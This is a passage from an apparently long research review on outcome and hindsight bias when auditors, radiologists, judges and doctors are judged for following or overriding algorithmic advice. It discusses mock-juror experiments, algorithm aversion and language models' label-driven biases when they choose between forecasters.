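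The records also have different weaknesses. An auditor writes down what she tested and why while she is doing the work, so a reviewer may have hundreds of pages that predate the result. But she knows she may need these papers to defend herself, and she can make a thin check look thorough. A car's records aren't written in self-defence, but the manufacturer decides what the car stores. US law requires cars with event recorders to save basic crash data such as speed, but not data from partial automation. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved images of the road and what the sensors had detected recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. The NTSB knew where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash, but had no recording of what was in front of him.

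A lawsuit against an auditor is meant to settle whether she must pay damages, so a biased judgment of her care can directly lead to a wrong verdict. The NTSB states on its page about the San Antonio crash that its purpose is to find the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Many of its recommendations don't depend on anyone having been careless. For instance, it asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances away from the road, which would be sensible even if the driver had done nothing unusual. Hindsight can still distort such advice by making a repeat of the last accident seem more likely than it is, so that an expensive precaution seems worthwhile.

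Aiming at prevention is not enough to keep an investigator's findings separate from blame. The San Antonio police and Ford were both parties to the NTSB's investigation, and the police retrieved the data from the car's airbag computer. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

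## Are people who followed or overrode an algorithm judged fairly once the result is known?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an opinion article about the first negligence claims against England's public health service that list AI as a possible factor. The review points out that a doctor can get into trouble for following AI advice that proves wrong or for overriding AI advice that proves right. Because negligence cases like these take years to reach a verdict, most of the evidence on how people judge them comes from experiments with invented cases.

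### What the experiments vary

A test of outcome bias must vary only the result, but few experiments on algorithmic advice do this. In most of them, every version of the case ends badly, and the versions differ in what the algorithm advised or whether the person followed it. These experiments show how advice affects blame after a bad result, but not how much of the blame comes from the result, because nobody rates the same decision after a good one.

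Fixing the result can also fix whether the algorithm was right. If a doctor reads a head scan, sees no bleeding and sends the patient home, there are four possibilities:

| | The patient has no bleed | The patient has a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marked the scan clear, and she followed it | The tool was right | The tool was wrong |
| The tool flagged a bleed, and she overrode it | The tool was wrong | The tool was right |

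When every patient in an experiment has a bleed, every doctor who overrode the tool rejected correct advice, and every doctor who followed it accepted wrong advice. If participants blame overriding more, they may be reacting to the warning, which the doctor had when she decided, or to the fact that the warning proved correct, which she learned later. To separate these reactions, an experimenter would also need ratings of cases in which the patient had no bleed.

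No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to all four cells. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) is the closest. In that experiment, a principal handed a risky financial decision to an agent, who could decide himself or use an algorithm, and then rewarded or penalised him. The researchers varied whether the principal knew how the investment had turned out, and knowing the result biased the evaluations in both cases. But the agents chose whether to use the algorithm, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Using it also meant handing it the decision, which is different from hearing its advice and then following or overriding it.

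In an experiment reported in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) had 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who had made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computer aid. The students rated the quality of the decision and how likely they would be to recommend the doctor. A doctor who had used the aid got less credit for a correct diagnosis and less criticism for a wrong one.

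Some of this softening could be fair. If a doctor makes a diagnosis with a program's help, the result is weaker evidence of her competence, whether it is right or wrong. But the students were also rating the quality of her decision. If the aid makes diagnoses more accurate, choosing to use it was a good decision, and the students seem to have given her little credit for that. Only about 15 students read each version, so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. It also didn't distinguish doctors who followed the aid from doctors who overrode it.

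### Following as a shield

In a second experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged how much a doctor was at fault in cases that all ended badly. The doctor agreed with a decision aid, followed it against his own opinion, overrode it, or had no aid. Participants found him less at fault when he followed the aid than when he had none, whether or not he agreed with it. When he overrode it, they found him about as much at fault as when he had no aid.

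The doctor who followed the aid against his own opinion is the hardest to judge. He made a mistake he might have avoided by trusting himself, but participants judged him less harshly than a doctor who had no aid. This leniency is fair if the aid is usually more accurate than he is, but less so if he gave up a better opinion for a worse one. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, though they accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers.

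*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) reports an experiment in which a physician's use of a diagnostic aid made no difference to jurors' verdicts in a malpractice trial. The researchers sent a DVD of the trial to a national sample of American adults eligible for jury service. The physician had to decide whether to operate on a patient who might have appendicitis. Jurors were more likely to side with him if he had operated when the patient had many symptoms or held off when the patient had few. He knew the symptoms when he decided, so the jurors were using the right information.

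Among jurors who found the physician liable, those who had seen him override the aid wanted to punish him more severely than those who had seen him follow it. This comparison is weaker than the one between verdicts because it leaves out everyone who sided with the physician. The jurors who found him liable after he followed the aid may have differed from those who found him liable after he overrode it. The physician who overrode the aid had probably also acted against the symptoms, since an aid that went by the symptoms would have advised surgery when there were many.

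### How reliable the aid was

These experiments may disagree partly because people who don't know how reliable an aid is have to guess. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors an invented lawsuit against an auditor who had missed a misstatement, and varied how reliable his aid was. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held him more responsible if he had overridden it than if he had used no aid, and less responsible if he had relied on it, even though it had been wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference.

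This is roughly how a fair juror should behave. An auditor who ignores a tool that is usually right takes a bigger risk than one who ignores a tool that is often wrong, and he can know this before anyone discovers the fraud. The experiment still doesn't show whether the jurors blamed the auditor the right amount, because they saw only a failed audit.

American judges gave auditors less credit for using an aid than these jurors did. In an experiment reported in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) asked judges to assess an alleged audit failure. The judges held an auditor who had made full use of an aid that missed the error no less liable than one without an aid, and they held an auditor who had used it incompletely more liable. In *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, Jennings,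 Kneer and Reckers (1993) found that 82 judges relied on an audit firm's internal guidance when they evaluated claims against the firm.

A firm that adopts a decision aid to help defend its work may give the court a new standard to hold it to. The standard existed before the audit, so a judge who applies it isn't using hindsight. But the result can still be unfair, because a firm that completes most of a demanding procedure could fare worse than a rival that never adopted one, even if the first firm's audit was more thorough.

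Auditors once checked a sample of a company's transactions, but newer software can check every one against a set of rules. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* describes an experiment in which 800 mock jurors read about an audit that had used one method or the other. Overall, the method did not affect how negligent jurors thought the auditors were. Jurors judged auditors more negligent for sampling only when the auditors had declared the company's internal controls sound. When the auditors had warned that the controls were weak, jurors blamed them less, regardless of method, and blamed the managers and the investor more.

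Jurors could reasonably credit the auditors for the warning because it came before anyone knew of the misstatement. Their criticism of sampling is more doubtful, since sampling was the established method and the auditing standards of the time dealt only with evidence gathered that way. Jurors who faulted the auditors for sampling were asking for more than the profession did, perhaps because they knew that a full check might have caught this error.

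### Following and overriding a recommended dose

When a medical AI recommends a treatment that departs from normal practice, a doctor can follow either the AI or normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed or overrode the recommendation. In every version, the dose he chose harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

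Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts lean heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
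|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

Both papers emphasise that physicians who overrode advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating. But those physicians gave five times the usual dose, which neither the AI nor normal practice supported, so their low rating is hardly surprising. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is more informative. Whichever dose they gave, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 points in 2023.

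Tacconelli and colleagues call their American results a replication. The pattern recurred, but the effect of the AI's support was only about a third as large as in the original study. Americans may have changed their minds about AI in the three years between the studies, or the samples may have differed in other ways. Both teams excluded many people for failing checks. After exclusions, Tobia and colleagues had 401 people who had read that the physician gave the standard dose as advised, but only 284 who had read that he gave it against advice. If similar numbers started in each group, some versions must have been harder to understand than others. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when everyone is included.

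An AI recommendation for a dose is evidence, available at the time, that the dose was a sensible choice. It is therefore fair in principle to rate a physician higher for having that support. How much higher depends on how often the system is right. Participants knew that the system had regulatory approval, which is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. When the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. The experiment included only 248 physicians, recruited from four university hospitals, so it is a rough guide to what a court's expert would say.

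### A bleed that the tool had flagged

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a similar experiment about radiologists in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. In each case, some jurors read a version without AI, some read that an AI tool had also missed the abnormality, and some read that the tool had found it. A fourth group read that the tool had missed the abnormality and that its false omission rate was 1%. A fifth read that the tool had found it and that its false discovery rate, the share of its positive findings that are wrong, was 50%.

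In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. With about 130 people in each group, the six-point drop could easily be chance. The rise is less likely to be chance, and the odds of a finding against the radiologist were roughly twice as high when the AI had flagged the bleed as when there was no AI. In Garris (2025), *Fault Lines*, Bernstein says that the size of the effect surprised his team.

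The rise does not necessarily reflect bias. A radiologist who clears a flagged scan had a warning that one working without AI did not. The flag is also evidence that the bleed was visible, at least to software, which weakens the defence that nobody could have seen it. This second inference depends on knowing afterwards that the flag was correct, but it is still a fair way to judge how hard the bleed was to see. It becomes unfair if the juror concludes that the radiologist should have known this particular flag was correct.

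### Do error rates make the verdict fairer?

Among jurors who read that both the tool and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who also learned the tool's false omission rate. Bernstein tells Garris that people who know the error rates are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the tool. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning the error rates corrects this belief.

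The experiment can't establish that error rates correct the jurors' bias against the radiologist. Lower blame is more accurate only if the blame was too high to start with, and the experiment didn't measure how much the harm had raised it, because every version described a missed abnormality and a harmed patient.

A false discovery rate of 50% only weakly excuses a radiologist who cleared a flagged scan and missed a bleed, because half of the flagged scans do show one. Suppose a careful radiologist reads 100 flagged scans, 50 of which show a bleed. She recognises 45 of the bleeds and never sees one that isn't there. She will clear the other 55 scans, and five of those patients, or 1 in 11, will be bleeding. If the tool had marked a scan clear, the risk of a bleed was perhaps 1 in 100. A juror who understood the 50% figure might reasonably expect the radiologist to ask a colleague before clearing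 a flagged scan.

The figure should raise or lower a juror's blame depending on what the juror believed before. A juror who assumed that 95% of flags were correct should become more lenient on learning that only half are, while one who assumed 10% should become harsher. If Bernstein is right about what most people believe, blame should fall, but it could fall too far. A juror might treat 50% as a coin toss and decide that the flag gave the radiologist no information. In the British audit of a similar tool, about 8.5% of all scans showed a bleed. If bleeds were as common here, a flag that is right half the time would raise the chance of a bleed about sixfold.

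Bernstein's explanation fits the false omission rate less well. If a juror thought the tool was perfect, she would learn from the 1% error rate among clear results that relying on it was slightly riskier than she had assumed, which is no reason to blame the radiologist less. Hindsight bias may explain the drop in blame better. Because jurors knew that there was a bleed, they may have guessed that the risk had been far above 1%, like the panel member who put it at 1 in 5. In that case, learning the error rate would have lowered their guesses and corrected a bias. Researchers could test this by asking jurors how likely a bleed had seemed.

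Researchers could also add versions in which the patient turned out to have no bleed. This would show whether error rates reduce the effect of the result, by narrowing the gap between ratings after good and bad results, or only make jurors more lenient toward the radiologist by the same amount after both.

A lawyer who presents an error rate also has to choose which patients it covers. In the British audit, Pettet and colleagues found that 69 of the tool's 165 flags were wrong, a false discovery rate of 42%. Many of the false flags came from patients moving during the scan, or from tumours and calcium deposits that looked like blood. If the tool distinguished bleeds from other scans equally well elsewhere, about 77% of its flags would be wrong at a hospital where 2% of scanned patients had a bleed, but only about 14% at a hospital where 30% did. A patient with stroke symptoms is more like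 those at the second hospital, so an average over all scans would make the radiologist's decision to override look safer than it was.

The tool's error rate also doesn't account for the radiologist's own reading of the scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared AI tools with radiologists who could see the tools' results. The tools wrongly flagged 293 scans that showed no bleed. The radiologists wrongly reported a bleed on only four, so they rejected at least 289 false flags. They missed 12 bleeds in total, so they rejected at most 12 correct flags. At least 96% of their overrides were therefore right.

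That figure would help a jury more than the false discovery rate does, because it describes the risk that remains after a radiologist has reviewed and cleared a flagged scan. Jurors would be unlikely to work it out from the cases they see, because patients don't sue over flags that a radiologist correctly ignored.

Radiologists seem to regard overriding as normal. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only 2 of 65 said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. A court that asks what competent colleagues would have done may hear that most would have relied on their own reading, but that would not prove that the radiologist in the case had looked carefully.

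### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether it matters how the radiologist reached her conclusion. Their experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports the figures. All 282 participants read that an AI tool had correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist had found none. The patient was then given t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse, and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the tool's finding. In the other, she read it first without the tool and then again with it.

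Participants decided that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when she read the scan once, and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figures above give an increase of 41%.

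Jurors may fairly consider how often a radiologist read the scan, and in what order, because that is part of how she made the decision. If she forms an opinion before seeing the tool's answer, she has two partly separate sources of information. If she then looks again because the tool disagrees, she has taken its warning seriously. The participants mostly didn't hold it against her that she had missed the bleed twice, as a harsher juror could have, but more than half still found against her.

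Jurors may have thought that the radiologist who read the scan only once dismissed the machine's warning too quickly. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that can't be quite right here, since she had overridden it. The experiment didn't test participants' reasons. It also had no version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, so it can't show whether jurors were rewarding the extra reading or her forming an opinion before seeing the flag.

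The 74.7% for a single reading is close to the 72.9% in the team's earlier experiment, which used the same case. The 52.9% for two readings is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. This suggests that reading twice removes most of the penalty for overriding a correct flag, although comparisons between separate experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care news site, nobody yet knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the tool also misses the bleed.

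### Judges who take an algorithm's advice

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested some legal scholars' prediction that the public will treat judges much as Bernstein's jurors treated the radiologist, and found little support for it. These scholars expect that a judge who follows an algorithm can pass the blame to it, while one who overrides it will have to explain why she ignored a warning.

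Respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice is either to grant probation, which she follows, or to send the driver to prison, which she overrides. In the first study, 2,765 respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. They blamed her slightly more when she had followed the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overridden it (by 6%) than when she had decided alone. The difference between following and overriding was too small to be reliable. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

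In a second study, with 1,423 new respondents, neither following nor overriding the algorithm had a statistically significant effect on how much respondents blamed the judge. Ozer and colleagues looked for reasons why following it had not protected her. Reading that she had followed the algorithm made people more likely to think she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who thought so blamed her more. The researchers estimate that this accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of following, but they warn that the estimate is fragile, and they could not distinguish the effect of following from zero.

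When the judge had overridden the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Overriding raised blame above that of a judge who had decided alone only among the more trusting respondents, who were a minority of the sample. The average does not show this disagreement, which could matter on a jury of twelve.

It made little difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The first study found no reliable difference between the algorithm and the probation officer. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a similar result, although its experiment varied whether people behaved selfishly, not how a risky decision turned out. When someone had followed advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, by about a tenth of the typical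 spread of answers. They did not punish the person any less for following a human than for following an AI.

The studies asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference between judges and doctors. Participants in the malpractice experiments decided whether a professional had met a standard of care, and a tool's advice can help show that. Ozer and colleagues asked how much the judge was to blame for a death. People may also expect a judge to decide for herself in a way they don't expect of a radiologist; one respondent comment about judges was "they hold the office".

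Equal blame for following and overriding isn't necessarily fair either. If the algorithm has any skill at predicting who will offend again, a judge who releases a driver against its advice takes a bigger known risk than one who releases him on its advice. Someone who considered only what was known at the time would blame the judge who overrode the algorithm more. Respondents on average did not, perhaps because the pedestrian's death outweighed everything else in the story. They were also told that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, but not how often it was right. Jurors in the audit experiment by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton treated following and overriding very differently when the aid was highly reliable.

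## Are machines judged by their results more than people are?

Suppose a scan-reading tool and a radiologist both clear a scan that shows a bleed, and a hospital panel then thinks worse of the tool. The panel may be giving the bleed more weight in the tool's case, or it may have a lower opinion of tools whatever the result. An experimenter needs ratings of both after good and bad results to tell which explanation is right. For example, people might rate the radiologist 80 out of 100 when the patient is fine and 60 when he is bleeding, and rate the tool 60 and 40. They prefer the radiologist by 20 points either way, but the bad result lowers both ratings by the same amount. If the tool's rating fell from 60 to 20 instead, people would be judging the tool more by its result than they judge the radiologist.

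Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) concluded in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and other people more by intentions. They gave short invented stories to 5,904 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing, and 150 to 200 people rated each version.

### A gamble with a town

In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can choose a plan that is certain to save half the town, or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Hidalgo and colleagues treat the two plans as equally good on average. Some participants read that the politician or algorithm tried to evacuate everyone and succeeded. Others read that the attempt failed and many people died, and still others read that the politician or algorithm chose the safe plan and saved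 half the town.

The two evacuation stories are suitable for measuring outcome bias because participants knew the odds and only the ending differed. But in their account of the experiment, Hidalgo and colleagues compare the politician with the algorithm after each ending, rather than comparing how each was judged after success and after failure. Participants thought the politician's decision was more moral than the algorithm's both when the evacuation failed and when it saved everyone. This shows a preference for the politician, but not that failure lowered participants' opinion of the algorithm more.

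Participants rated the politician and the algorithm about equally for choosing the safe plan. They seem to have objected to an algorithm taking risks with people's lives, even when the risky plan succeeded. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge machines by results alone, because the objection is to the decision. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people expect a politician to try to save everyone and give him credit for trying, but see an algorithm that tries and fails as defective. The results were similar in scenarios with a forest fire or a hurricane instead of a tsunami.

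Participants also considered the politician's actions more intentional than the algorithm's after a success, but equally intentional after a failure, even though he had made the same choice with the same aim in both stories. Unless this difference is chance, the ending changed how intentional at least one of the two seemed. A reviewer who tries to judge a person by his intentions could therefore still be influenced by the result.

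### What "outcome" means in the model

The conclusion about outcomes and intentions comes from a statistical model of responses to dozens of stories, which Hidalgo describes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. The model predicts how morally wrong participants found an action from how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Wrongness ratings rose almost entirely with perceived harm when a machine acted, but with harm multiplied by intention when a person did. This means that harm caused by a person counted for much more when it seemed deliberate.

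The model measures the outcome by participants' ratings of how harmful the action was, and those ratings depended on who had acted. After the failed evacuation, participants rated the algorithm's action as more harmful than the politician's, although the story described the same disaster. Someone who dislikes algorithms running evacuations might rate the algorithm's action as both more harmful and less moral. The two ratings would then be correlated even if the result had caused neither.

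Participants also tended to give machines middling scores for intention, but gave people either high or low ones. If the scores for machines hardly vary, it is hard to estimate from the model how much a machine's intention matters. People might care a great deal about a machine's intention if it had clearly set out to hurt someone.

The evidence that intention matters in judging people is stronger. Participants were harsher on a cleaner who used an old national flag to wash a bathroom floor than on a robot that did the same, and they thought the cleaner had acted far more deliberately. But they liked a human operator better than an algorithm when each played the wrong national anthem at a match, which looked like an honest mistake. A simple dislike of machines therefore doesn't explain these results. People seem readier to excuse a person's accident than a machine's, but we can't tell from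 this how either rating would have changed if the accident had done no harm.

Hidalgo and colleagues think their conclusion also explains why people want machines to be utilitarian, that is, to choose whatever does the most good overall. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. In any case, the robot in that story knows what each choice will lead to. Someone can want a machine to choose by the consequences it expects and still think it unfair to blame the machine for bad luck.

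### Driverless cars

Four of the stories are about road accidents involving either a human driver or a driverless car. In two, a pedestrian or a dog suddenly gets in front of the vehicle. In the other two, the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian or a dog on the pavement. In all four, participants judged the human driver less harshly and were more likely to say they would have done the same in his place.

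Every story ends with an injury, so we can't compare a crash with a lucky escape. The two falling-tree stories come closest to a test of outcome bias, because luck decides whether the swerving vehicle hits a dog or a person. Participants thought the accident more harmful when a driverless car caused it, and this difference was much larger when the victim was a pedestrian than when it was a dog. That could mean a worse result counts more heavily against a machine. However, the difference was small when a pedestrian ran into the road, and participants were rating how harmful the accident was, not how well the vehicle was driven.

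Participants may also have held the driverless car to a higher standard. If they believed that computers react faster than people, they could reasonably have expected the car to stop in time, and would then have rated it lower when it didn't. Whether that expectation was correct depends on what such cars can do, and the stories don't include that information.

Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had found the opposite, that people blamed human drivers more than automated vehicles. They suggest that the findings may be compatible, because the accidents in their own experiments had outside causes, such as a falling tree, rather than driving mistakes. If so, people might forgive a driver for bad luck but not for carelessness. Their automated cars also had nobody at the wheel, so the experiments can't show how people would divide the blame in a crash like the one in San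 Antonio, where a driver was supposed to be watching the road while the system drove.

### Losing confidence in a forecaster

Other experiments test whether people keep using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well students on a business degree had done, using details from their applications. A statistical model also made a prediction for each student. In 15 practice cases, some participants saw the model's errors, their own, or both, while others saw neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid based on the accuracy of their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

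Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, but seeing their own errors did not reliably make them less likely to bet on themselves. The same pattern appeared when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when the choice was between the model and a stranger, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

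Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was reliable in only three of the four studies that tested it.

Part of this loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, then saw it miss by an average of 23 percentile points (a student at the 50th percentile has done better than half the class). In the first study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Those who had seen them were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but most bet on their own forecasts, which was a mistake because those missed by about 27 points.

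This is distrust after error, which differs from outcome bias. The participants were deciding which forecaster to rely on next, not rating a past forecast, and past results are proper evidence for that choice.

### Later tests

People don't always give up on an algorithm faster than on a person. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people in Britain predict river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw advice, and could then revise their answer. Everyone saw the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the rest was good.

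The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.36. After the bad advice, this figure changed by almost the same amount for the algorithm and the expert, but the margin of error on that comparison was about ±0.27, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. Between the second round and the last, people's reliance on the algorithm grew by about 0.3 more than their reliance on the expert, though this result is also statistically weak.

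The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. In their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster for all ten bets, while Leffrang and colleagues let them move part of the way towards the advice. The sandbag players could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could tell that the first mistake was unusual.

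In a later study, *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska also did not find that people penalize algorithms more than experts for bad advice. They asked 212 people to imagine taking advice about plane tickets, a winter jacket or an investment from either an algorithm or an expert. Overall, people were more willing to return to the expert. But after following advice that proved wrong, they were not reliably less willing to return to an algorithm than to an expert. The losses were imagined, and the researchers excluded 154 of the 366 people who started, some of them for answering too quickly or too slowly.

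All the stories ended badly, so this experiment can't measure outcome bias either. Participants were much more willing to reuse a source whose good advice they had rejected than one whose bad advice they had followed, which makes sense if they were judging the source by its accuracy.

### When the reviewer is a language model

An organisation could use a language model to review decisions made by people and by other software. If the model favours people over software, or the reverse, it might give different reviews to two decision-makers with the same record.

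*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models in 2024. When asked to rate their trust in a human expert or an algorithm on various tasks, all eight gave the human higher scores on average. The researchers then adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment. They showed each model ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told it to bet $100 on one of the two forecasters. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied which was which.

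The models now favoured the algorithm, often even when it was the worse forecaster. The researchers' regression implies that, on a typical task, the smaller models picked the better forecaster about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31% when it was the human. Larger models did better. When both forecasters were labelled "algorithm", the models had no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the difference.

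Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six models released in 2025. The corresponding figures for the smaller models were about 98% and 93%. The remaining preference for the algorithm was borderline significant (p = 0.06), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 6% of the time. A model's bias as a reviewer can evidently shrink a lot from one version to the next, so an organisation would need to test the version it uses.

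In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 combine pairs of predictions into one. Before each round, they told it how far off each source had been in the previous round. GPT-4 gave predictions labelled as human about 1.5 points less weight, on a 100-point scale, than unlabelled ones. The difference was small, and GPT-4's stated trust in each source did not reliably reflect it when both sources made large errors.

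Feng and colleagues also write that the model penalized human errors more severely than machine errors, but their figures for the sources with large errors don't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight the model gave a source by 0.29 points if it was labelled as human and by 0.30 if it was labelled as a machine. The model did give the human source less weight to begin with.

Both experiments measure how a language model chooses between sources after seeing their errors. The model never rates a decision, so neither experiment tests for outcome bias. A researcher could test for it by having a model rate the doctor's decision to send her patient home, with and without the later bleed. The model could rate each version many times in separate sessions and, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, wouldn't remember its earlier ratings. The researcher could then replace the doctor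 with an automated tool and see whether the difference in ratings between the two endings grew. The cases would have to be invented or very recent, because the model's training data may include news reports of how a real accident ended, even if the case file leaves that out.

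## How does the prospect of being judged by results change the use of algorithms?

A doctor who expects a panel to judge her decision by its result can start protecting herself when she makes the decision. If she thinks the panel will judge her more harshly for a bad result after overriding a tool than after following it, she has a reason to follow advice she believes is wrong.

### How large must the gap in punishment be?

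Suppose a patient has an infection that will respond to only one of two drugs. A tool recommends drug A, but the doctor is 70% sure that drug B is the right one. If the treatment fails, a panel will review her choice. In this invented example, the panel's criticism costs her 10 points if she followed the tool and 30 if she overrode it:

| | Drug A works (30%) | Drug B works (70%) | Average penalty |
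|---|---|---|---|
| She follows the tool and gives A | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| She overrides it and gives B | 30 | 0 | 9 |

If she cares only about the penalty, she should give drug A, although this raises the chance of failure from 30% to 70%. She would override the tool only if the penalty for a failed override were below about 23 points. In general, a purely self-protective person follows advice she thinks is wrong when

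O / F > p / (1 − p),

where O is the penalty for a failure after overriding, F is the penalty for a failure after following, and p is the probability, in her view, that the advice is wrong. Someone who is 60% sure gives in once O is more than 1.5 times F, while someone who is 90% sure holds out until it is nine times F.

Most doctors also care whether the patient recovers. If this doctor loses a further 20 points in regret whenever the treatment fails, she loses an average of 21 points by following the algorithm and 15 by overriding it, so she gives drug B. She would then follow the algorithm only if the penalty for a failed override exceeded 50 points.

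In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a formal model on the same assumption, that an error is worse for the decision-maker when she deviated from a recommendation. They show that she then responds too strongly to the advice. They propose making recommendations less conservative and withholding information when the algorithm is least certain, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

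### Bail decisions in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied judges who began to receive recommendations based on predictions they could already see. Court officers in Kentucky used a checklist to score the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They then phoned a judge, who could learn whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge set bail within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

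Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After it took effect, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions were rare in such cases, so this is an increase of 30–40%. The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

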